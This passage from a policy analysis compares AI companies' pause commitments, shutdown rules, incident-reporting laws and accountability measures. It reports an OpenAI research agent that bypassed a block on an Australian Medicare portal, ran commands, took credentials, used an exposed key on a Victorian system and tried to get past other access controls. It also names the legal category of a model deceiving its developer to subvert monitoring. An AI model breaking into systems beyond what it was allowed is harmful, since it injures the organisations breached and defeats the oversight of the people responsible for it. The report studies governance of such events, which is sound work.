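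| Microsoft | Pause if it cannot sufficiently reduce a risk | The same | The company judges what is sufficient |

Microsoft's promise to stop is the plainest, since it covers both development and release and has no exception for competitors. The passages METR quotes from Google DeepMind's framework describe when a model may proceed, but readers have to infer that it must otherwise halt. Meta promises to stop developing a critical-risk model, but first investigates whether other barriers would prevent the catastrophe. If it finds some, it updates its framework and reassesses the model, which could move the model to a lower risk category.

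Magic's condition for stopping is unusually easy to check. If a model exceeds certain benchmark scores before the company has adequate tests for dangerous abilities, Magic halts development until the tests are ready. An outsider with the scores and dates could tell whether Magic had stopped when required, although deciding whether the tests are adequate still takes judgement.

### Anthropic's revisions

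Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was the last version to include a general commitment to pause, which the company dropped in February 2026. Under that version, Anthropic would delete a model's weights if it could not secure them even with interim measures. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, a board member described the new approach as more flexible than "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

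Anthropic clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Any company is free to do that, so the sentence adds no duty. The actual commitments are in an appendix about competitors, which in version 3.4 covers three scenarios:

- If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
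- If there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, Anthropic will delay until its own protections are at least as good.
- If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily delay.

In the appendix, Anthropic does not promise to delay when a close competitor has weak safeguards, even though it gives that situation as its reason for rewriting the policy. Its firm commitments apply where a delay would disadvantage the company least, because it either has a comfortable lead or faces rivals who are equally careful.

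The two promises to delay also have a narrow trigger. "Highly capable" refers only to the threshold for automated AI research, so a model that could replace scarce weapons experts would not activate either promise unless it also crossed that threshold. Anthropic still requires its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, to approve the risk report if the company goes ahead largely because competitors pose similar risks. Compliance with this requirement can be checked, but both bodies could approve every time.

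### OpenAI's pause in 2026

The first real test of OpenAI's stopping rule came on 7 August 2026, when the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model in development, had reached the Critical level for cyber. Under its framework, OpenAI should halt further development at that level until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard.

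*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy and put its largest planned run on hold. Some Astra training continued in more secure systems. OpenAI gave both Astra and the Hugging Face attack as reasons, so the pause is not clear evidence that the threshold alone would have stopped any work.

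It is also hard to tell whether OpenAI followed its rule, because outsiders had no finished Critical standard against which to judge the safeguards. In its 2025 framework, the company said it expected to update the document before any model reached Critical, but on 18 August it was still rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

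OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). It released the model with stronger protections two days later, 27 days after the first warning (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). This is consistent with the framework, which treats a Critical rating as a reason for better safeguards, not a permanent ban. The company later held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards (OpenAI, November 2026).

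OpenAI's framework also takes competitors into account. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. Because OpenAI commits only to considering a release, it could release or withhold the model without breaking this clause.

### Shutting down a running model

Under California's vetoed SB 1047, developers could not have started training a covered model until they were able to promptly shut down the training, the model itself and every version under their control. They would also have had to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure, since a hospital or power company might depend on the model. The later state bills left this duty out.

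OpenAI has since voluntarily adopted a rule of this kind for its research systems. The company can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). An auditor could check this limit by timing a shutdown, and it is far more precise than any of the company's conditions for halting development.

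The 35 seconds start only when somebody gives the instruction. In August, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then had another 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm, and were expected to pause the activity if they could not. A dangerous agent could therefore run for about an hour after the system first detected it. Still, the rule rightly requires a pause when staff are uncertain, whereas under most company frameworks somebody has to conclude that the risk is unacceptable before anything stops.

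### Amodei's proposal to block training

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed giving government part of the decision. On 30 November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he set out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and pacing the frontier.

The Greek news site InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that, under the last principle, the authorities could block the training or deployment of a model if its abilities had passed certain limits and its safeguards had not improved to match. Amodei had earlier called for a power to "block or deter deployment", according to Miami Herald's *Anthropic CEO says government should be able to block new models*. Extending that power to training would also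 cover models that a company never releases.

The proposal includes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a more capable model can help improve future models. This would be easy to check from the dates when training ended and when researchers first used the model. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait itself. It has also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to protect the weights better and improve the model's alignment. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* adds that the company has paused the general release of new advanced models. None of these steps followed from a fixed rule in its policy.

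Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further than he does and have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

### Arguments over fixed stopping rules

The case for a fixed rule is that companies are under commercial pressure when they decide whether to pause. Anthropic's recent delays were costly and came in the same month as its stock-market debut. A company that decides case by case may pause when investors are patient and continue when they are not. Under a rule written in advance, continuing would be a visible breach.

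Fixed rules also make it easier for competitors to trust each other. If every developer adopted Anthropic's promise to match its competitors once all of them had contained the risk, they could all keep that promise while having weak safeguards, because none would have to act first.

Anthropic's main argument against unilateral rules is that a pause by a careful company might make the world less safe. The least careful developers would then set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that this situation has not yet arisen. The argument depends on how long the pause lasts and how close competitors are, since a company with a six-month lead could pause for six weeks and remain ahead.

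A better objection is that the rule itself may be wrong. An automatic halt tied to Anthropic's old threshold for novel weapons would have stopped many models that the company did not think posed the threat the threshold was meant to catch. But a company can correct a faulty threshold without removing the duty to stop. Replacing a firm promise with discretion also weakens trust in other promises. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now regard all such commitments from AI companies as worthless.

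The argument about competitors is much weaker against a law that binds all of them, which is partly why Amodei wants one. The argument still applies to developers in countries the law does not cover. Amodei proposes to address this by restricting China's access to advanced chips and data centres, so that American companies can be more careful.

A law would also need someone to decide when safeguards had fallen behind. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports mandatory risk assessments but thinks a determined company could probably game any assessment that legislators specified. He is equally sceptical of Amodei's promise that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, because Amodei does not explain how the company would discover this.

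## Incident reporting, whistleblowers and internal accountability

When a safeguard fails, the developer is usually the first to know and sometimes the only one. Many frontier AI documents therefore require developers to report incidents to an authority, protect employees who raise concerns, or make a senior person answerable for safety. The reporting rules set deadlines in days or hours, but these apply only to events that meet the definition of an incident. An OpenAI model's break-in at an Australian government website in June 2026 would probably not have met the American definition.

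### What counts as an incident

SB 53 and the RAISE Act both require developers to report a "critical safety incident", and they define it in the same way. The amended New York text, published by the New York State Senate, lists four kinds:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
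- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out this behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Only the last kind can occur before anyone is harmed. Stealing a model's weights would not by itself be a critical safety incident, however capable the model.

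Amendments to California's bill narrowed some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm", according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

The EU also defines serious incidents by harm, but the harm can be much smaller. Under the AI Act, a serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Code of Practice also sets a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of model weights, so a signatory would have to report stolen weights to the EU's AI Office even if nobody had used them.

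### The deadlines

| Document | What has happened | First report due | Clock starts when | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | The signatory learns that its model was involved | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | The same | The same |
| EU Code | A death | 10 days | The same | The same |
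| EU Code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days | The same | The same |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days | The developer discovers the incident | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | The developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so | A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services |
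| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | The developer discovers the risk | An appropriate authority, such as the police |

The Code allows more time to report a death than a cyberattack, probably because authorities can still limit the damage from an attack that is spreading.

Accounts of the New York deadline agree on 72 hours but differ on when that period begins and whether a shorter deadline also applies. Governor Kathy Hochul's memo on signing the bill in December 2025 counted the 72 hours from the developer's "determination" that an incident had occurred, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The final text adds the second trigger, reasonable belief, and the sponsor's announcement, New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety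 Bill Signed Into Law*, also mentions it. CSIS contrasts New York's single figure with California's tiered deadlines, but the two laws have the same 24-hour tier.

The second trigger, reasonable belief, makes New York's rule considerably stronger. A developer decides for itself when it has determined that an incident occurred, so a cautious legal department could postpone the reporting deadline by continuing to investigate. Reasonable belief depends on what the developer already knew, so further investigation would not postpone the deadline.

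### The Medicare breach

The Medicare Statistics Reporting Service is a portal with figures on Australia's public health insurance. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent bypassed a block after the portal denied it certain information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reproduces much of the company's explanation. OpenAI was running an experimental model that lacked the full safeguards of its public products and was not intended for release. During internal training and evaluation, OpenAI asked the model to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions. The model gained non-public access to the portal, where it ran commands, wrote files, and retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed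 anyone's medical records.

OpenAI discovered the breach in mid-August, while reviewing older training and evaluation activity after the Hugging Face attack. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the company did not notify the Australian government until 10 September, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI emailed the notice to a public mailbox for disclosures, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, and attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts". The company apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and conceded that it should have handled its response better.

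If mid-August means 15 August, OpenAI took 58 days to notice the breach and another 26 to tell Australia, 84 days in all.

The first public account was also incomplete. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said that the agents' contact with three other government websites appeared "entirely normal". But OpenAI later said that its agents had used an exposed access key to query a Victorian health reporting system, and had tried unsuccessfully to bypass access controls at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. A report made within days of discovery might have contained similar mistakes, but a developer can correct them. The Code requires updates at least every four weeks until the signatory has resolved the incident, and both state laws let developers file an amended report.

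### Whether OpenAI would have had to report it

The breach almost certainly does not meet the American definition. Nobody took model weights, nobody died or was injured, and there is no sign of damage near $1 billion. The deception category comes closest, because the model got round a control, but that control belonged to the Australian portal. The category covers only a model that deceives its own developer, which no public account of the breach describes.

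Both laws cover models that a developer has trained but not released, so internal-only use would not have exempted OpenAI's model. New York's reporting form must also include a question about whether an incident involved internal use. However, outsiders don't know whether this model was trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the RAISE Act was not yet in force.

The argument for a report under the Code, which OpenAI has signed, is stronger. The model broke into another organisation's computer system, and the Code counts cyberattacks among serious cybersecurity breaches. OpenAI could reply that the breach of a statistics portal was not serious, although the model also took credentials. It could add that the model was never on the European market and that the breach happened in Australia. The point about the market is open to dispute because the Code covers serious incidents throughout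 a model's life cycle, but the AI Office might well accept the point about location.

The table shows what would have followed if each document had covered the breach, assuming that OpenAI discovered it on 15 August and already knew enough for every deadline to start running.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was it reportable? | Almost certainly not | Almost certainly not | Arguable |
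| Deadline if it was | 30 August | 18 August | 20 August |
| Days from deadline to OpenAI's actual notice | 11 | 23 | 21 |
| Who would have received the report | California | New York | AI Office in Brussels |

None of these reports would have gone to Australia, whose systems had failed to detect the intrusion. Companies there currently decide for themselves whether to disclose such incidents, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*.

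New York's deadline is a fifth as long as California's, but each applies only to events that meet the law's definition. The OpenAI breach met neither. Even if New York's definition had covered it, a report within 72 hours of discovery would have reached an authority 61 days after the breach. OpenAI's slow detection caused more than two-thirds of the total delay.

### What Australia's review recommended

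The Australian government ordered a Rapid Review of the Medicare portal breach in September and published its 18 recommendations on 10 November, but not its findings. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes Recommendation 3, that the government "consider" mandatory, time-bound reporting of AI safety incidents, including "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents". The breach can fairly be described as an agentic cyber incident, so this wording would cover it even though nobody was hurt.

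Recommendation 4 asks the government to explore ways to encourage companies to report incidents and near misses. One option is a "limited use" protection, which restricts authorities' use of voluntarily reported information in enforcement action against the company that reported it. Aviation regulators have long used similar protections to learn about near misses. A company that expects its own report to become the main evidence in a lawsuit has a reason to keep investigating rather than report. But a company could also make serious negligence harder to punish by disclosing it, so the wording of the protection matters a great deal.

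The government accepted all the recommendations, and rapid notification is one of the six obligations it plans to legislate. But Piper Alderman notes that the announcement of those obligations did not mention limited use protections, which a parliamentary committee had also recommended expanding. Computertrends reported that OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament in October they would welcome a law requiring them to report breaches by their agents. When a journalist asked whether the June breach would have violated the proposed laws, Albanese did not answer directly.

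### How wide the definition should be

Defining incidents by death or catastrophe limits what California can learn from SB 53. The law is meant to generate evidence about AI risks to inform later policy, according to a Carnegie Endowment report that Ziosi co-wrote. The report lists models gaining unauthorised access to external databases among the risks that have already become real, but developers would not have to report most such cases under SB 53 unless they caused serious harm. The report concludes that California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

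Too many reports are also a danger. The Carnegie report lists triage, or deciding which incident information needs attention first, among California's early choices. The four Australian websites show why this is difficult. At one, the model clearly broke in, and at another, it used a key that the agency may not have meant to expose. At the other two, agents mostly retrieved public statistics and technical data, apart from the failed attempts to bypass controls. A duty to report anything unusual would have left an official to work out which of four reports was urgent. One of the Carnegie report's writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, the Californian agency that has to do this work.

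A definition based on the model's conduct could be wider than California's without covering everything. For example, a rule could require developers to report whenever a model enters someone else's computer system without permission. That rule would cover the Medicare breach and possibly the Victorian one, and investigators could check compliance against access logs. "Misaligned behaviour", the other term in the Australian recommendation, is much harder to apply because it might include a chatbot that flatters its users, and two engineers could disagree about whether a given answer qualified.

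The public will see little of what developers report under any of these rules. In New York, the reports are exempt from the state's freedom of information law. The final text of the Act allows the new office to pass them to other government bodies, which is what the Senate's announcement means by expanded access. From January 2028, the office will publish an annual summary of anonymised, aggregated information. This could show whether incidents were becoming more common, but not whether a particular company had reported on time.

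Large developers in New York must also send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They must do this every three months unless the office agrees to another schedule. California has a similar duty but lets the developer set any reasonable schedule. These summaries could alert officials to risks from unreleased models before an incident, although a developer could leave out a break-in at a statistics portal if it didn't regard the break-in as a sign of catastrophic risk.

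### Whistleblower protection

Employees can tell an authority about a failure that their company has not reported. CSIS found whistleblower protections in seven of the nine documents it reviewed, but they differ a good deal in strength.

California's whistleblower protections are the most detailed in the main frontier documents. SB 53 protects employees who disclose to a regulator or their employer a violation of the law or a danger to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). This special protection covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, give the person who made a report monthly updates, and share reports and responses with officers and directors every quarter.

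These protections would have done little for an OpenAI employee who wanted to warn Australia about the Medicare breach in August. The breach was probably neither a violation of SB 53 nor a catastrophic risk. SB 53 protects disclosures to California's Attorney General, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to a foreign government or a newspaper. California's general whistleblower law might have protected an employee who told an American authority that the company had broken another law.

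New York's final Act has no whistleblower section, but the state's general labour law forbids employers from retaliating against workers who report what they reasonably believe to be a breach of the law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. An employee who reported that a company had concealed a critical safety incident could rely on that law. New York does not, however, require the anonymous reporting channel or the regular updates to directors that California does.

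The Code mentions whistleblowers only in its examples of good practice, such as a signatory telling its staff about its whistleblower policy every year. But the AI Act extends the EU's existing whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act. In both Europe and New York, therefore, enforceable protection comes mainly from outside the document that covers frontier AI.

### Who is responsible inside the company

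All twelve company policies that METR counted include accountability plans. The Code specifies the contents of such plans in more detail than the American laws do.

| Element | EU Code | SB 53 and RAISE Act | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible people | Defined roles, including an executive who monitors systemic risk | No required safety officer; New York requires three named contacts for official inquiries | AI Office; New York's new office |
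| Board oversight | A board committee or another suitable independent body | No required committee; in California, directors receive internal whistleblower reports | AI Office; investigators in California |
| Internal audit | Somebody, such as the head of internal audit, assures that the risk process works | A published description of internal governance practices | AI Office; anyone can read the American descriptions |
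| Records | Incident records for at least five years | Unredacted versions of published documents for five years | Investigators |
| Review of the framework | Every 12 months, or sooner if needed | Every year | AI Office; the public, if the review leads to a published change |

SB 53 requires a large developer to describe its internal governance practices in a framework and to follow that framework. The think tank Brookings describes this as requiring internal governance systems, but how much the law demands depends on what the developer writes. A developer could commit to maintaining a strong internal audit team or only to holding occasional meetings between managers.

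New York's named contacts are easy to verify, but their job is to receive questions from officials, and the Act does not make them responsible for safety. More usefully, the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cybersecurity agency, advises government bodies, critical infrastructure operators and large enterprises to appoint a named executive who is accountable for the risks of both the organisation's and attackers' use of AI. The guidance is not specifically for AI developers, but it would be easy to adapt, and an inspector could then identify the executive and ask what they knew.

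The Code also bars the executive who monitors risk from running the core business that creates it, such as research or product development. The AI Office could check this from an organisation chart, but it would need interviews and internal documents to find out whether anyone listened to that executive. Board committees, which the White House Accord also requires, are similarly hard to assess. Minutes show that a committee met and what it received, but they can be thorough even if the committee approves every proposal.

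Anyone can check a company's website and see that its framework is missing or has changed without explanation. An unreported incident is harder to find because the evidence is in the company's own logs. Unless a victim notices or an employee speaks up, an authority would need some other reason to look for it.

### Penalties

Only large developers can be fined under either state law for failing to report an incident. A start-up with $400 million in revenue that trained a frontier model would have to report incidents but could not be fined for failing to do so.

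The RAISE Act's penalties cover unreported incidents, missing documents, materially false statements and failure to comply with the company's own framework, and rise to $3 million for a repeat violation. SB 53 penalises the same failures but has no higher maximum for repeat violations. Only the state can sue for these penalties, so an organisation whose systems were damaged by a model would have to rely on other laws. In California, however, an employee who suffers retaliation can sue and recover legal fees.

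The AI Act allows a fine of up to $600 million for a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, 200 times New York's maximum for a single repeat violation. The Act requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and only the Code sets deadlines in days. If a signatory reported a cyberattack on the eighth day, it would have missed the Code's deadline, but the Commission would still have to show that the delay was undue before imposing a fine.

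OpenAI is not expected to face any penalty in Australia. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the agent broke no current law. It also gives a weaker reason for the lack of a criminal case: the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

The Rapid Review recommends that officials consider criminal penalties for egregious breaches of regulation, a new "failure to prevent" offence, or both (Recommendation 8). A company would commit the offence if its model engaged in harmful conduct that the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent. The AI researcher Toby Walsh wants the people who run AI companies to be criminally liable because the companies are too wealthy for fines to deter them, Bot Mutiny reported. His argument seems reasonable for New York's maximum fine, though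 fines based on turnover are a more serious threat. If Australia creates the offence, courts will have to decide which steps were reasonable, and a company's audit reports and incident records will probably be the main evidence on both sides.

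## Whether overlap shows agreement on what is necessary

The same measures appear in so many documents that it is tempting to conclude that developers need them. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. The documents ask for the same things.
2. Their authors are committed to those things.
3. The authors reached them separately.
4. Whatever informed bodies separately agree on is probably necessary.
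5. So the shared measures are probably necessary.

If several frameworks recommend the same practice, that is good reason to believe the practice is necessary. The evidence is weaker if the frameworks were written by people who trained together, or if the organizations publishing them allow only recommendations they already want to carry out.

The claim that the documents contain the same provisions is true only when they are compared broadly, because rules under a shared heading such as "capability threshold" can differ in how they would apply to the same model. The claims about commitment, independence and necessity depend on other evidence.

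### How firmly companies commit themselves

A company can mention a measure in its policy without promising much. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at the nonprofit SaferAI graded the same twelve company policies that METR coded. They scored each policy from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores partly measure commitment, because a promise that a company "will" do something earned more than a statement that it "may consider" doing it.

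| Company | Elements in METR's count (of 9) | SaferAI score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 34% |
| OpenAI | 9 | 33% |
| G42 | 9 | 24% |
| Meta | 9 | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 9 | 20% |
| Microsoft | 9 | 18% |
| Amazon | 8 | 18% |
| xAI | 6 | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 5 | 16% |
| Magic | 7 | 11% |
| Naver | 5 | 10% |
| Cohere | 4 | 8% |

The median score is 18%. The six policies that contain all nine of METR's elements average 25%, and the other six average 13%, so policies with all the elements tend to make firmer and more detailed commitments. But scores differ a lot even among policies with identical entries in METR's table. Microsoft's and Anthropic's policies both have every element, but Microsoft's scores about half as much.

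The companies are most definite about how they decide whether a model may proceed, and ten of the twelve score at least 50% on that criterion. They are much vaguer about pausing, and most use phrases such as "as appropriate". None of the twelve promises to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

A company that copied the best-scoring passage on every criterion from its peers would score 54%, three times the median. Some of those passages come from less prominent developers such as G42, the only company with a formal management committee for AI risk. This suggests most companies could promise more than they do, although a developer with weaker models may find it easy to publish an ambitious policy because it expects never to have to apply it.

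Some commitments also weakened during the study. In its February 2025 draft, xAI promised that outside experts would test its safeguards, but in the August 2025 version it says only that it "may" give such experts unredacted copies of its publications. Google DeepMind's older framework set one threshold at roughly double the 2020–2024 rate of AI progress and named the three internal councils that could review decisions. Version 3.0 refers instead to "historical rates" and an "appropriate governance function". Stelling and colleagues could track changes only at these two companies, and they acknowledge that a company might simplify its public text while improving its internal practice. Neither company explained its changes, so outsiders can't tell whether that happened here.

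The benchmark is deliberately aspirational, so a score of 18% does not mean that a company lacks 82% of what safety requires. The study also grades written policies rather than practices. A company with excellent practices and a short policy would score badly, while xAI received credit for promising to share evaluation results even though it released Grok 4 without the usual report on the model. A threshold set far too high can earn as many points as a sensible one. Two researchers did the first round of scoring and two others checked it, but the line between "partially" and "moderately" addressing a criterion is a matter of judgement. SaferAI also helped to write G42's framework, which came third.

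These weaknesses matter more for the ranking than for the finding about vague wording. The study prints the quotations behind its 780 individual scores, so readers can see that "would" became "may" even if they don't accept the percentages.

### Whether companies kept earlier pledges

Past conduct tests commitment more directly. Sixteen companies joined the White House commitments of 2023. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%.

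Companies scored worst on the security of model weights, averaging 17%, with eleven scoring zero. Yet this is one of the most widely shared measures in the frontier documents, appearing in eleven of the twelve company policies and eight of CSIS's nine texts. If overlap were a good guide to commitment, companies should have scored better on it than on most other measures.

A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence that a company kept its promise, which doesn't prove that the company broke it. Only one of the eight commitments obliged companies to publish anything, companies have good reasons to keep security details private, and some of the signatories hardly develop models of their own. The study therefore shows only that the public could not verify whether companies kept the pledge. The researchers conclude that companies making public commitments should also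 disclose how they meet them, in a form that outsiders can verify.

The Seoul pledge was easier to check because it required a published document by a fixed date. The Midas Project, a group that tracks companies' promises, reported in February 2025 that most of the original sixteen signatories had not met every part of it. Its announcement, carried in Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), named Mistral AI, Meta and xAI among those that fell short. This is a strict test, because a company that missed one detail fails it along with a company that did nothing. Some companies published their frameworks late, and others still had none by December 2025.

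The most recent broad assessment is Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D−. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally, though all four companies' policies contain all nine of METR's elements, including conditions for halting development.

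The Index covers practice as well as policy, but it also depends mostly on what companies disclose. The institute says it could not assess how much companies spend on protecting model weights. It keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so readers cannot see how far the reviewers disagreed. One of its 37 indicators records whether a company endorsed a public statement on superintelligence, which is more a political position than a safety practice. Mistral, which publishes its models' weights, replied that the framework does not suit how it develops models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. The evidence also predates OpenAI's pause in August and Anthropic's delays in November, both of which would count in the companies' favour.

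Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the Index as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement. Legislators have shown some commitment by attaching penalties to their rules, though a company that faces a fine may comply whether or not it believes in the measure. But the American statutes mostly require companies to describe their safeguards and follow their own descriptions. The penalties therefore show how seriously legislators take disclosure, but are much weaker evidence of their views on any particular safeguard.

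### How separately the documents arose

Agreement between separate groups is good evidence that they are right, because they are unlikely to make the same mistake. The groups that wrote the frontier AI documents were mostly not separate. CSIS describes "parallel cross-pollinating processes" between autumn 2023 and 2025, in which the same people and firms worked on one text after another.

Yoshua Bengio publicly supported California's SB 1047 and, shortly after the governor vetoed it, began chairing a working group for the EU Code. Rishi Bommasani, a researcher at Stanford, vice-chaired another of the Code's working groups and co-wrote the report on frontier AI that California's governor commissioned after the veto. State legislators coordinated their bills. Many of the same civil society groups took part on both sides of the Atlantic, some funded by the same philanthropists. Meta, Google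 DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI commented on nearly everything.

There is nothing improper about this. Few people understand frontier models well enough to help write the rules, and it would be strange if governments did not consult them. But it does reduce how much each additional document adds. If every pair of authors has the same correlation *r* between their errors, statisticians can estimate how many fully separate opinions *n* documents are worth:

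effective number of opinions = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

Collecting more documents hardly helps once their authors share many assumptions. If the correlation between documents were 0.1, CSIS's nine would count as five separate opinions. At 0.5, they would count as 1.8, and even a thousand documents would count as slightly less than two. These figures are only illustrative, because nobody has measured the correlation for these texts.

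Later legislators revised what they copied, which counts in favour of the measures they kept. New York started from California's law, SB 53, but shortened the deadline for reporting incidents and added a stricter trigger. The measures that survived this kind of revision have been considered by a second group of people. However, CSIS also suspects a "lock-in effect", in which the New York and Massachusetts bills quickly moved towards SB 53 once it had passed in a form that industry could accept. If a measure survived because the previous legislature had already won the political fight, its survival is much weaker evidence that it works.

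A better reply is that the companies are rivals. Meta and OpenAI have little reason to help each other, so when both accept a duty, each presumably thinks the burden is acceptable. Stelling and colleagues similarly argue that one company's commitment to a measure is evidence against another's claim that the measure is impractical. This reasoning holds even if the companies didn't work separately, as long as each was free to refuse.

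A company's agreement to a safety measure is weak evidence that it considers the measure necessary if it would have adopted the measure anyway. Most companies would protect their model weights even with no concern for public safety, because the weights are their most valuable property. Letting outsiders test a model, or stopping its training, goes against a company's immediate interests, so agreement to those measures is stronger evidence of what the company believes. The documents overlap least on those measures.

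### Necessary, sufficient, feasible and acceptable

The last step of the argument goes from "informed bodies agree on this measure" to "this measure is necessary". Several different properties could explain the agreement:

- A measure is **necessary** if developers cannot keep risk at an acceptable level without it, whatever else they do.
- It is **sufficient** if it keeps risk at that level by itself.
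- It is **feasible** if developers can carry it out at a bearable cost.
- It is **acceptable** if nobody with the power to block it does so.

Publishing a safety framework is feasible and acceptable to most companies, but it is harder to show that publication is necessary. A developer could follow an excellent framework in secret, and its models would be no more dangerous. Publication may well be worth requiring because it helps outsiders notice a bad framework or a broken promise, but it reduces risk only if someone acts on what they read.

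There is a stronger case that developers need to protect the weights of dangerous models they intend to keep closed, because theft defeats their other safeguards. This case depends on how theft works, so it would be just as strong if only one document required weight security, and ten more documents would add little to it.

CSIS describes the most widely accepted measures as the "minimum common denominator agreeable to stakeholders". It names four of them as a baseline for responsible oversight but doubts that they would be enough even if every country made them law. One reason it gives is that skilled attackers can often get past current safeguards.

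Companies' own release conditions have the same limit. They typically require a company to run certain tests before releasing a model, but passing those tests does not establish that release is safe. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) urges companies to develop these necessary conditions into sufficient ones, which governments could then use to decide when to relax an international limit on AI development. The paper suggests asking American and Chinese experts which methods would address each risk, which would be a good test of how deep the agreement goes. It expects many contradictory answers and no clear majority.

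### What experts recommended outside the documents

Expert surveys offer another kind of evidence besides document counts. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) invited 92 specialists to take part in a survey in April and May 2023, before any of the frontier policies and laws discussed here existed. Fifty-one responded, about half of them from AI companies and the rest mainly from universities and civil society. They rated their agreement, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), with 50 statements about what companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks) should do.

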